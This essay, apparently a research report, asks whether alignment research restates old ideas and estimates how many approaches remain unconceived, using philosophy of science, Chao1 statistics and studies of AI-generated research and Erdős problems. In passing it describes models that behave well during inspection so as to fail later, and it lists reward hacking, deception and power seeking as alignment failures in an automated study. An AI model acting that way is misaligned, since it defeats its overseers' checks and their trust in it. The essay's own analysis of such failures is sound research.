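Some critics think that AI safety has overlooked the field of system safety, whose engineers have for decades studied accidents in dangerous systems that software helps to run. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this field, particularly from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Dobbe argues that developers cannot make an AI system safe through the design of the model or algorithm alone, and that they must also analyze where people will use it, whom it will affect, and which institutions surround it.

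Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that AI safety researchers often neglect ordinary engineering work, such as specification, testing and maintenance, even though safety problems are often worst there. They want researchers to study real failures instead of relying on theory, and affected communities to help decide what counts as safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, contrasts Leveson's lessons with the technical approach to AI safety but welcomes the report's mention of system safety.

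These critics complain more about neglect than about repetition, but neglect makes repetition likely. A researcher who has never heard of hazard analysis may spend years reinventing it. The neglect is not total, though, since *Catching Treacherous Turn* deliberately modeled the layers of a box on nuclear power plants.

One reply comes from *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which accepts that many technical areas of AI safety count as safety engineering but argues that defining the whole field this way would exclude projects that belong in it. This answers people who regard AI safety as a technical branch of engineering better than it answers Dobbe, whose version of safety engineering includes institutions and politics.

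Another reply is that the two fields face different dangers. AI control researchers assume that a model might behave well during inspections so that it can fail later, which a faulty valve does not do. An engineer who estimates how often each part fails would need a new method for a part that chooses when to fail. Computer security is a closer precursor in this respect because it has always dealt with adversaries. But alignment researchers should still learn about maintenance and institutions, since a hostile model could exploit weaknesses in either.

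Safety engineers proposed hazard analysis and better institutions for AI, while alignment researchers proposed debates and quantilizers. This difference is some evidence that researchers arrive at the same proposals because they share a background. If the problem itself left few options, people with such different training should have agreed more. However, the two groups were not working on quite the same problem, so the comparison is far from perfect.

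### How to tell the explanations apart

A better test would give one problem to two groups with different backgrounds and compare their proposals. Suppose 1,000 proposals are possible, but 100 researchers with the same background consider only 50 of them and each pick one at random. They will produce about 43 different proposals, and the remaining 57 or so will be repeats. Ideas will seem to be running out, even though the group has missed more than 950 possible proposals.

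If a second group of 100 people, with a different background, considers a different 50 proposals, none of theirs will match the first group's. If only 50 proposals exist, the two groups will have about 38 in common. The number of repeats within each group is the same either way, so only the overlap between groups can distinguish the two cases.

The groups would have to start from a plain description of the problem, without the failed solutions and hints that ELK's entrants received. Because different fields use different words, judges would also need to compare the mechanisms, without knowing who proposed them. Conjecture's Refine program might have provided a second group if it had recruited more widely.

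To test how much rediscovery happens because earlier work is hard to find, editors could send authors the closest precursors before publication and record how many withdraw or change their claims. This would measure how many restatements better searching could prevent, but not how many ideas remain to be found.

If researchers converge because a problem leaves few options, several of them should find each option soon after it becomes possible. Two teams published inoculation prompting on the same day, which fits this pattern. Logical induction does not fit, because it appeared decades after it became possible.

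## What does rediscovery imply about approaches nobody has thought of?

An unconceived approach is a workable approach that nobody has yet stated. Nobody can give an example of one, so any estimate of how many exist must rest on indirect evidence. Philosophers of science have the same difficulty with scientific theories and have argued about it for longer.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford described the problem of unconceived alternatives in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, a method he calls eliminative inference. The method is reliable only if they have thought of all the plausible rivals, and Stanford argued that in the past they usually had not.

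Kyle Stanford's most detailed cases come from the study of heredity. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) recounts two of them. Darwin supposed that parents' features directly cause their children's features, and did not consider that genetic material might cause both. August Weismann did not conceive of a way for specialized cells to carry full copies of an organism's hereditary information. Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives a longer sequence, from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of.

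The worry is old. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that there are probably a thousand hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive", and Pierre Duhem asked why light had to be either a swarm of projectiles or a wave. Stanford added historical evidence for what earlier writers had mostly assumed.

### What the history of science can show

Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's sample is biased. It consists of successive theories about the same phenomena, so all but the latest are bound to look mistaken. It also contains only cases in which a better theory turned up, because nobody can point to a case where scientists had definitely thought of everything. Showing that scientists are bad at thinking of better theories does not show that there is always a better theory to find.

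The same history is compatible with opposite conclusions. If there are only five plausible theories of heredity and scientists have discarded four, the fifth is probably right, but if there are 5,000, they have learned almost nothing by discarding four. Past failures are a bad sign only if there are many plausible ways to fail, and Stanford's cases do not establish that there are. But in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff says that the optimists' main challenge is to provide evidence that plausible alternatives are unlikely to exist.

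Another reply, from the philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, is that a community can think of things its individual members miss. Three Victorian biologists overlooked some alternatives, but other scientists found them within a few decades, and far more people work in science now.

Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answers that modern scientific communities are more likely than earlier ones to miss alternatives. Gentleman amateurs could study what they liked, but professionals need their colleagues' approval to get jobs and grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported studies of unorthodox ones. He also cites simulations by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who share more information agree sooner but are more likely to settle on a wrong or inferior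 view.

Alignment researchers have published many of their ideas on forums, which don't require peer review. As more of the work moves to conferences, the field could, by Stanford's argument, become less open to strange ideas even as it grows. This is speculative, since conferences also bring in people with different training.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists routinely fail to think of good alternatives to their theories, but denies that this makes current theories worthless. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron, yet these physicists all believed in negative charge, which they could manipulate in experiments. A theory nobody has thought of may therefore keep much of what we now believe.

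### Do safety methods have the same problem?

Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* applies the argument to methods, instruments and experiments, which brings it closer to alignment. Blind trials, in which people do not know who is getting the treatment, were possible for centuries before the first recorded one, in which commissioners appointed by Louis XVI investigated animal magnetism in the late eighteenth century. Logical induction also needed no new technology, and it may have been possible for decades before anyone thought of it.

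If two theories contradict each other, at most one is true, so a good rival that nobody has thought of is a reason to doubt the theory we have. But two safety methods can both work, so discovering a better one wouldn't make the current one less effective.

Stanford's argument has more force against claims that somebody has considered everything. A pessimist who says alignment is impossible because every known approach fails is relying on eliminative inference. So is a developer who says a system is safe because it survived every attack the testers could think of. For the developer, the unconceived alternatives are attacks. ARC's ELK game shows why they matter, since one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a training strategy, whether or not the builder had thought of it.

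The historical evidence is also weaker for alignment. Stanford knows that the missed theories were plausible because later scientists accepted them. No alignment method has yet solved the problem for highly capable systems, so nobody can say that researchers in 2005 missed the answer. At most, we can show that they missed ideas that later researchers found useful.

### Correcting the arrival rate

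A simpler question is how quickly new ideas arrive. If a share $r$ of the proposals that look new are restatements, then

$$\text{true rate}=(1-r)\times\text{apparent rate}.$$

Suppose ten apparently new proposals appear each year. If $r=0.7$, three of them are new. If $r=0.9$, one is new, and if $r=0.95$, there is one new idea every two years. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured $r$ for the field, but they show that a small error in $r$ matters more when $r$ is high.

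The correction can also change a trend. Suppose the number of apparent novelties triples from 10 to 30 a year as more people join the field, while $r$ rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The field will look more productive, but it will still produce three new ideas a year.

Reviewers will miss some restatements. If seven of ten proposals are restatements and reviewers recognize 60% of them, they will find 4.2 on average and count the other 5.8 proposals as new, nearly twice the true number. Dividing the share of proposals they identify as restatements by the share of restatements they recognize corrects for this, since $0.42/0.6=0.7$. Reviewers' recognition rate could be estimated by adding known restatements to the proposals and counting how many they identify.

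Even a perfect correction gives only the rate at which new ideas appear. Three new ideas a year could come from a dozen undiscovered ideas or from thousands. To estimate how many remain, we have to look at which ideas people repeatedly rediscover.

### Counting species nobody has seen

Ecologists who survey a forest miss some species, and they estimate how many from the species they saw only a few times. The method comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking during the Second World War, when he needed to estimate the frequencies of rare elements in German ciphers, including elements that had not yet appeared in any intercepted message. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 with Turing's permission. According to *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity* (Chao, Chiu and colleagues, 2017), Good had forgotten Turing's proof by then and worked out another.

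To apply the method to proposals, sort $N$ of them into kinds. Let $f_1$ be the number of kinds with exactly one proposal, and $f_2$ the number with exactly two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

We can see why by imagining that any one of the $N$ proposals arrived last. It would have been the first of its kind only if no other proposal was of the same kind, which is true of $f_1$ of them.

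The statistician Anne Chao used the same information to estimate how many kinds are missing. Her estimator, now called Chao1, takes three steps.

1. All the unseen kinds together have a probability of about $f_1/N$ of supplying the next proposal.
2. The kinds seen once together have a probability of about $2f_2/N$. If we set aside a member of a pair, its kind is left with one proposal, and there are $2f_2$ such members. Each kind seen once therefore has an average probability of about $2f_2/(Nf_1)$.
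3. Unseen kinds are presumably no more common, on average, than kinds seen once. Dividing their total probability by this average gives a minimum for how many there are:

$$\frac{f_1/N}{2f_2/(Nf_1)}=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Adding this to the number of kinds already seen gives Chao1. (The exact formula multiplies the addition by $(N-1)/N$, which makes little difference for 100 proposals.)

Chao and colleagues show that the Chao1 minimum is close to the true number if the unseen kinds are about as easy to find as the kinds seen once. For example, if 1,000 equally easy ideas are found by chance, with an average of one discoverer each, then 368 have no discoverer, 368 have one and 184 have two. Chao1 estimates the number with none as $368^2/(2\times184)=368$, which matches the true number.

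### One hundred invented proposals

Suppose a reviewer collects 100 alignment proposals and sorts them into 12 broad families. A colleague sorts the same proposals more finely, into 40.

| | Coarse sorting | Fine sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Families seen | 12 | 40 |
| Families seen once ($f_1$) | 4 | 20 |
| Families seen twice ($f_2$) | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that the next proposal starts a new family | 4% | 20% |
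| Estimated number of families | 12 + 4 = 16 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 13 to 40 | 48 to 114 |

An estimated three-quarters of the families are already known if proposals are sorted coarsely, but less than two-thirds if they are sorted finely. The intervals use Chao's variance formula and account only for chance in which proposals turned up. They are wide because the estimates depend heavily on a few rare families.

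Neither reviewer has made a mistake. In the ELK report, for example, one strategy penalizes complicated reporters and another penalizes slow ones. A reviewer could group both under "penalties on the reporter" or count them as separate families. Chao1 can give almost any estimate depending on how finely the reviewer sorts. If all 100 proposals go in a single family, the estimate is one family. If every proposal is its own family, a version of the formula for cases where $f_2=0$ gives about 5,000.

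One in five further proposals would be new by the fine standard, but only one in 25 by the coarse standard. If the fine families are subdivisions of the coarse ones, about four-fifths of the proposals that are new by the fine standard would be new variants within an existing coarse family. This may be why authors think they have found something new while reviewers think they have seen it before.

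Category size matters even more when we ask whether any unseen family works. Suppose each family has a 10% chance of containing a workable method, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 34% with four unseen families and 93% with 25. But if many of the 25 would fail for the same reason, their chances are not independent, and 93% is far too high. The objection test is a reasonable guide to which proposals belong in the same family for this purpose.

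Real collections of proposals are harder to use. About 20 of the 197 entries for the ELK prize fell outside the main families, so $f_1/N$ is at most about 10%, but nobody outside ARC can calculate Chao1 without seeing which entries resemble each other.

### When people copy each other

The estimators treat each proposal as an independent draw from a fixed set of possibilities, which is far from true of alignment proposals. The next table shows what happens to the fine sorting if a few proposals are added, lost or put in the wrong family.

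| Change to the 100 proposals | Chance of a new family | Estimated number of families |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 65 |
| Ten families seen once each gain a copy | 9% | 43 |
| Four families seen twice each lose a proposal | 25% | 112 |
| Five families seen once turn out to restate common ones | 15% | 49 |

Copying makes the search look more complete than it is. In the table, when ten people repeat ideas they have read, the number of unseen families appears to fall from 25 to three, although nobody has searched anywhere new. Counting one author twice can cause the same error. New Things Under the Sun describes a study in which 197 new research keywords, or 5.6% of the total, were each introduced by more than one paper in the same year. That figure probably exaggerates independent discovery, because some authors used the same new keyword in several papers.

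Avoiding repetition has the opposite effect, making the number of unseen ideas look larger than it is. A researcher who wants credit for a new idea may drop a proposal after learning that someone else has published it. If only four such repeats are missing, the estimate rises from 65 families to 112. Undetected restatements also inflate the number, because a reviewer who doesn't recognize an old idea under a new name counts it as a kind seen once, and both estimates depend on how many kinds were seen once.

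These errors work in opposite directions and may not cancel out. Shared reading probably has the largest effect in alignment, because it influences nearly everyone, so the estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. This is a guess, and estimates from a large collection full of unrecognized restatements could easily be too high.

### Harder ideas and new tools

Some ideas are also much easier to reach than others. Suppose there are 500 easy ideas, with an average of two discoverers each, and 500 hard ideas, with an average of 0.1. About 520 ideas, 452 of them hard, will have no discoverer. We should expect about 181 ideas with one discoverer and 138 with two, so the Chao1 estimate of the number of undiscovered ideas is only about 119, less than a quarter of the true number.

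Good–Turing is much more reliable in this case. It correctly gives a 17% chance that the next discovery will be new. Hard ideas contribute little to this chance, however many there are, because people so rarely find them. A low $f_1/N$ therefore means that the same kind of search will seldom turn up anything new, though many ideas may still be left to find.

New technology changes the set of ideas that people could have. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, distinguish an alternative that nobody has conceived from one that is still inconceivable, and treat the distinction as relative to a particular person or scientific community. Rowbottom gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who found the density of the Earth using a torsion balance, which measures tiny forces by the twisting of a wire. He did this in 1798, long after the death of Newton, who had supplied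 the theory of gravity.

Inoculation prompting is a similar case, because the models it needs did not exist in 2010 and a survey of alignment proposals from that year could not have included it. An estimate of the number of available ideas based on that survey might have been right for 2010, but it would have been too low for 2025. New technology can also make old ideas irrelevant. A method for checking goals that programmers write by hand is of little use if nobody writes them that way, so an estimate based on old proposals may include approaches that are no longer worth finding.

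### Nearly exhausted, or a shared blind spot?

Researchers who keep proposing the same ideas may be running out of new ones, or they may all be overlooking the same large set of ideas. Suppose a reviewer starts out giving equal weight to three hypotheses: few ideas remain, many remain in a shared blind spot, or many remain and researchers are searching widely. Suppose also that frequent repeats are 90% likely if few ideas remain or if there is a blind spot, and 10% likely if the search is wide. Seeing frequent repeats should then lower the reviewer's confidence in a wide search from 33% to 5% and raise the other two hypotheses to 47% each, without helping the reviewer tell which of those two is true.

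Estimators for unseen species cannot settle this. If 100 researchers with the same background consider only 50 of 1,000 possible proposals, as in the earlier example, Chao1 will estimate that there are about 50 proposals in total. The other 950 do not appear in the data, because nobody in the group would choose them.

*Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* extrapolates from collections of ideas that people generated in parallel. It finds very little overlap, so heavy repetition is not inevitable when many people work on one problem. It estimates about 1,000 unique ideas in the narrowest subject and more than 2,000 in broader ones. These totals have a similar limitation, because they cover only the ideas that an unlimited number of comparable people would generate. Someone with a very different background might add others.

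The best remedy is to count communities instead of people. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes an estimator called Chao2, which uses the number of independent samples that contain each species. It suits animals that live in flocks, which are hard to count one by one. For proposals, everyone who reads the same websites would form one sample, and an idea would count once in that sample however many people repeated it.

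With two communities, Chao2 estimates the total number of ideas by comparing those that only one community had with those they share. If each produces 43 ideas and they have 38 in common, the estimate is about 50. If they have none in common, it is about 1,900. That would be too high if the true total were 1,000, and estimates from two samples with no overlap don't deserve much trust. Still, the lack of overlap does suggest that each community has searched a small part of the space. Independent communities are hard to find, since alignment researchers can read each other's work.

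### Does a failed search count as evidence?

Searching for a new approach and finding nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, studied when a failure to find alternatives to a theory supports that theory. Van Basshuysen (2015) objected that their proof begs the question against anyone who thinks only observations can support a theory.

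Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* calculates how strongly a failed search for alternatives suggests that none exist, using the same method applied earlier to failed searches for precursors. Suppose that before the search there is a 20% chance that no alternative exists, and that scientists would have a 90% chance of finding one if it did. After they find nothing, the probability that none exists rises to 71%. If they had only a 30% chance of finding one, it rises to 26%.

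Dellsén suggests four signs that scientists would probably have found an alternative if one existed: the subject suits human ways of thinking, researchers are willing to consider alternatives, many skilled people are looking, and they have been looking for a long time. Alignment shows three of these signs only weakly, because it involves minds that may be unlike ours, the field is small, and most of its researchers are new. Their willingness to consider alternatives is harder to judge. Conjecture and AE Studio have deliberately looked for neglected ideas, but the forum post *Science advances one funeral at a time* argues that peer review and funding decisions reward small steps within an accepted framework. Researchers should therefore be slow to conclude that no other approaches exist, particularly if the people who looked had similar training.

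Another option is to search deliberately for ideas that researchers are likely to miss. *Cracking the AI Mirror* (2026) describes a system that split around 7,500 machine learning papers into small conceptual parts. One model learned which combinations of parts make sense, and another learned which combinations a typical researcher would think of. The system then looked for sensible combinations that researchers would be unlikely to propose. A similar search of alignment papers might find neglected combinations of known ideas, but it would not produce an approach that needs a part found in none of the papers.

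### Why a rare approach may matter most

Both estimators count every kind of proposal equally, but developers just need something that works. If every known family fails for highly capable systems, then only the 4% of further proposals that fall outside the 12 coarse families could work. It would take 25 proposals on average to find one from a new family, but the search could still be worth the effort.

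If the known families work only some of the time, a new one is also valuable, even if it works no better than they do. Suppose a safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions. Another from the same family may miss exactly the same ones, in which case using both would still let through 10%. Adding a safeguard that also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce this to 1%.

Rarity is not a sign of quality. Some ideas are rare because most people who think of them see the flaw and never write them down. These are hard to tell apart from rare ideas that are good, and researchers have often failed to distinguish them. Darwin published his theory of pangenesis in 1868, three years after Mendel presented work that contained much of what Darwin was missing. A survey of theories of heredity at that time would have counted Mendel's as a type that appeared only once, with nothing to show that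 it was better than the others.

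## Do AI systems propose new alignment methods or restate old ones?

AI systems can now carry out a whole alignment experiment, from reading earlier work to proposing a method, writing the code and training a model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), released by Anthropic in August 2026, tests how well they do this. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes.

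Four agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the score with the others. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

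The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one that a method closes. If a model starts at $s_0$ on a benchmark and reaches $s$, where 1 is perfect, that share is

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over several benchmarks, which penalizes uneven results. Closing 90% of one gap and 10% of another counts as 30%, while an arithmetic mean would give 50%.

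For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the failures. The table shows the share of the gap closed by the best AI method and the best human idea, with figures from Anthropic's full report (2026).

| Alignment failure | Best AI method | Best human idea |
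|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No ideas collected |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | No ideas collected |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No ideas collected |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

A human idea scored zero unless it improved every benchmark without damaging the model's abilities. The only idea for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but failed the check on abilities. The AI methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

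The comparison gives the AI an advantage. On most failures, its score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck, and the agents learned from each attempt. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In an earlier Anthropic study, two researchers had seven days to revise their methods for training a strong model with supervision from a weak one. They recovered 23% of the performance gap. Claude agents later recovered 97%, but they had about 800 hours of working time in total.

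### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. In 30 runs, the agents had to first implement a researcher's idea and then improve on it, while in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

In a further experiment on jailbreaks, some teams of five agents started with five different human ideas, one each, while others shared a single idea or had none. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured their diversity in bits. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread across 3.7 families, compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams that shared one. This extra diversity disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4 bits (1.3 families).

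Every run began with a survey of human research, so the experiment tested only whether one more idea helped an agent that had already read the literature, not whether human ideas are useful to AI researchers at all. The results suggest that giving agents varied starting points will not keep their search varied if they all optimize for the same score.

### What the agents proposed

The agents wrote up 1,601 methods, most of which followed the literature closely. Of the sycophancy methods, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique Wei and colleagues published in 2023. Of the power-seeking methods, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the agents mostly converged on methods favored in the literature and improved them. The agents took these methods from earlier work and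 usually had to acknowledge it, because each short paper needed at least five references.

The winning method for sycophancy combined two known techniques. Activation steering pushes a model's internal calculations away from a pattern associated with flattery, and self-distillation then trains the model to give the resulting less flattering answers without steering. With only ordinary training on example answers, the agents closed at most 6% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation raised this to about 19%, and allowing everything, including steering, raised it to 26%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the combination seems to have been useful.

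On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were similar. The model, Gemma-2-2B, would state a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradict it under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for a more welcome answer. Both proposals train the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. Both write-ups cite a paper by Chua and colleagues for this approach, known as consistency training. The researcher also cited a 2025 paper by Irpan and colleagues, who had already tried it on the same model to reduce sycophancy. The AI's list of related work omits that paper and gives the wrong date for the one by Chua and colleagues.

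An obvious objection to consistency training is that it may teach the model to contradict or ignore whatever a user adds to a question. The AI's method addresses this with pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so the model must learn to correct only the false one. The human proposal addresses it with examples in which the user pushes for the correct answer. Both refine a published mechanism, and neither guarantees that the model will avoid the problem.

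### Did the study measure novelty?

Chen and colleagues measured novelty as well as performance, but only with AI judges. Three Claude models searched the web for earlier work and scored each idea from 1 to 100 on dissimilarity, which is how much the idea differs from anything published, and on surprise, which is how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it.

| Ideas | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
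|---|---|---|
| 30 human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| 30 typical AI ideas | 37 | 33 |
| 7 winning AI methods | 42 | 36 |

On the judges' scale, a dissimilarity of 21 to 40 means the idea is a close variant of a published technique, and 41 to 60 means it adds a substantive component or combination. The average human idea is therefore slightly more novel than the typical AI idea, but neither is far from published work. The scores may be unreliable because one of the judges was the same model that wrote the AI ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that AI reviewers pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

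The agents produced more unusual ideas when required to. In two extra runs, they could train a method only if a judge scored its surprise above 60. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On sycophancy, the agents closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% after a similar number of attempts without the filter, but the winning method did worse in simulated conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. On power seeking, the winning method matched the earlier score and did much better in the simulated conversations.

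Some of the increase in novelty may not be real. The agents could resubmit proposals without limit, so the filter would tend to let through ideas that the judge overrated, much as best-of-$n$ sampling does. Still, the runs suggest that the agents' ideas were conventional partly because of what they were asked to optimize, since an agent rewarded only for its score has little reason to abandon a published method that works.

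These experiments could not have shown whether AI can think of a wholly new approach to alignment. People had already chosen the failures and built the benchmarks, and a method had to produce results after half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues contrast such tasks with problems like eliciting latent knowledge, where no benchmark can measure whether an agent is succeeding.

### Ideas that looked new to experts

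In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues asked experts to review proposals for research on language models without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The experts rated the AI's proposals as more novel than the human ones.

Si and colleagues' system mostly generated near-duplicates. It produced 4,000 ideas per topic, and about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. When Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran the same system with 500 ideas per topic in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, 138 remained. Generating eight times as many ideas produced only about 45% more distinct ones.

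In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers then scored the finished projects. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the average novelty score fell by 1.05 points for AI ideas and by 0.01 for human ones. AI ideas had scored higher on expected effectiveness, at 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments, AI ideas scored 4.13 and human ideas 4.78, but the difference was not statistically significant.

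The fall in effectiveness scores is unsurprising, because many ideas work less well than they sound. It is harder to explain why novelty scores fell, since carrying out an idea does not change what others had already published. Reviewers' novelty scores evidently depend on more than prior work, perhaps including how promising an idea seems. Neither study established whether the ideas were already in the literature.

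Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents might be plagiarized and to search for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents as new proposals, and the other 14 were examples that earlier teams had published to show what their systems could do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of the method in one or two papers). If the score was 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors to confirm the overlap.

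The source papers' authors confirmed substantial copying in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total was 18 (36%) including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original. Two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples were among the confirmed cases, so the experts who rated AI ideas as novel may have missed some of their sources.

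Only seven of the twelve confirmed documents are restatements as this report uses the word. They scored 5, meaning that their methods matched existing ones step by step. The other five mixed methods from two or three papers, and such a combination can be new even if the document should have cited those papers. Counting only the seven restatements, the confirmed rate is 14%.

The study has other limits. The 24% figure comes from only 50 documents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The experts had limited time and probably missed some sources, but being told to look for copying may also have made them see it too readily. AI wrote all the documents, so we cannot tell whether human proposals would have done better under the same scrutiny. The models were also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

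### The Erdős problems

Priority is easier to check in mathematics, because the question is already written down and readers can see whether an earlier paper answers it. The best record concerns the more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a database of them. A problem marked "open" there may already have a solution that searches have missed.

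In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems that were marked open. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers. Experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

Of the 13 solutions, four seemed to be new and nine were already in the literature. Aletheia had located five of those nine in the literature itself. It worked out the other four on its own, and people later found earlier solutions to the same problems. So half of the eight solutions Aletheia worked out itself were rediscoveries.

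Feng and colleagues found that searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions, and they cut that count to four because they found earlier solutions in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered one problem, though its authors apparently did not realize it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that another had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

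Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first AI solution to an open Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977.

A community wiki tracked such cases until June 30, 2026. Its categories, as counted in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), include these:

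| AI contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| Worked largely alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| Worked largely alone, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| Built on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| Searched for earlier work | 77 |

If the first two groups do not overlap, people found a precursor for 24 of 81 problems, or 30%. This is only a rough guide to the rate of rediscovery, since the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified answers. The share can also rise without any new AI solutions, because a problem moves from the first group to the second when somebody finds an older paper.

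In his next attempt, in January 2026, Barreto worked with Liam Price and used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum user with a record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. But Barreto, who is also one of Feng's coauthors, says the argument closely follows earlier human work, so by the four counts the mechanism was largely old even though the result was new.

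The unit distance problem is a much stronger case of novelty. In 1946, Erdős conjectured how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians generally believed him until May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. AI can therefore produce a new mechanism as well as a new result, at least when the problem is precise and people can check the answer.

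Two recent tests make copying less likely. For one, the research group Epoch AI (2026) selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17. The models Epoch AI had tested could not have learned these solutions in training, because their published knowledge cutoffs all came before the solutions. An unnoticed older solution could still exist, and Epoch AI warns that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

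The other test, First Proof, used ten research problems that their contributors had fully solved without publishing the solutions. In October 2026 the best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, by a standard that allowed minor errors. These successes are independent rediscoveries, and they show that a model can reach an existing result without having read it.

### Repeating old ideas and finding them

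AI could make rediscovery more common. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They checked Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not copied its four rediscovered solutions directly, but could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training. The user may also not know that a source exists. And if thousands of researchers consult the same few models, they will share a background even if they have never read the same papers.

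The same models can find earlier work that people miss. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 located published solutions missing from the Erdős problems database, and ten more for which it found partial progress. Mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved. A model can search for a mathematical idea even when papers word it differently, so it matters less that the papers are scattered.

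AI could raise or lower the share of published ideas that are restatements, depending on how these effects balance. In this invented example, people drop every proposal they recognize as a restatement and publish the rest as new.

| Situation | Restatements per 100 proposals | Share recognized | Published as new | Restatements among those published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 20% | 90 | 44% |
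| AI repeats more | 80 | 20% | 84 | 76% |
| AI improves searching | 50 | 80% | 60 | 17% |
| Both | 80 | 80% | 36 | 44% |

In the last case, the published literature is no more repetitive than before, but only 20 of every 100 proposals are new instead of 50. Researchers could make up for this by generating more proposals, since Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. But the duplicates among the ideas generated by Si and colleagues' system suggest that the number of new ideas would grow much more slowly than the number of proposals.

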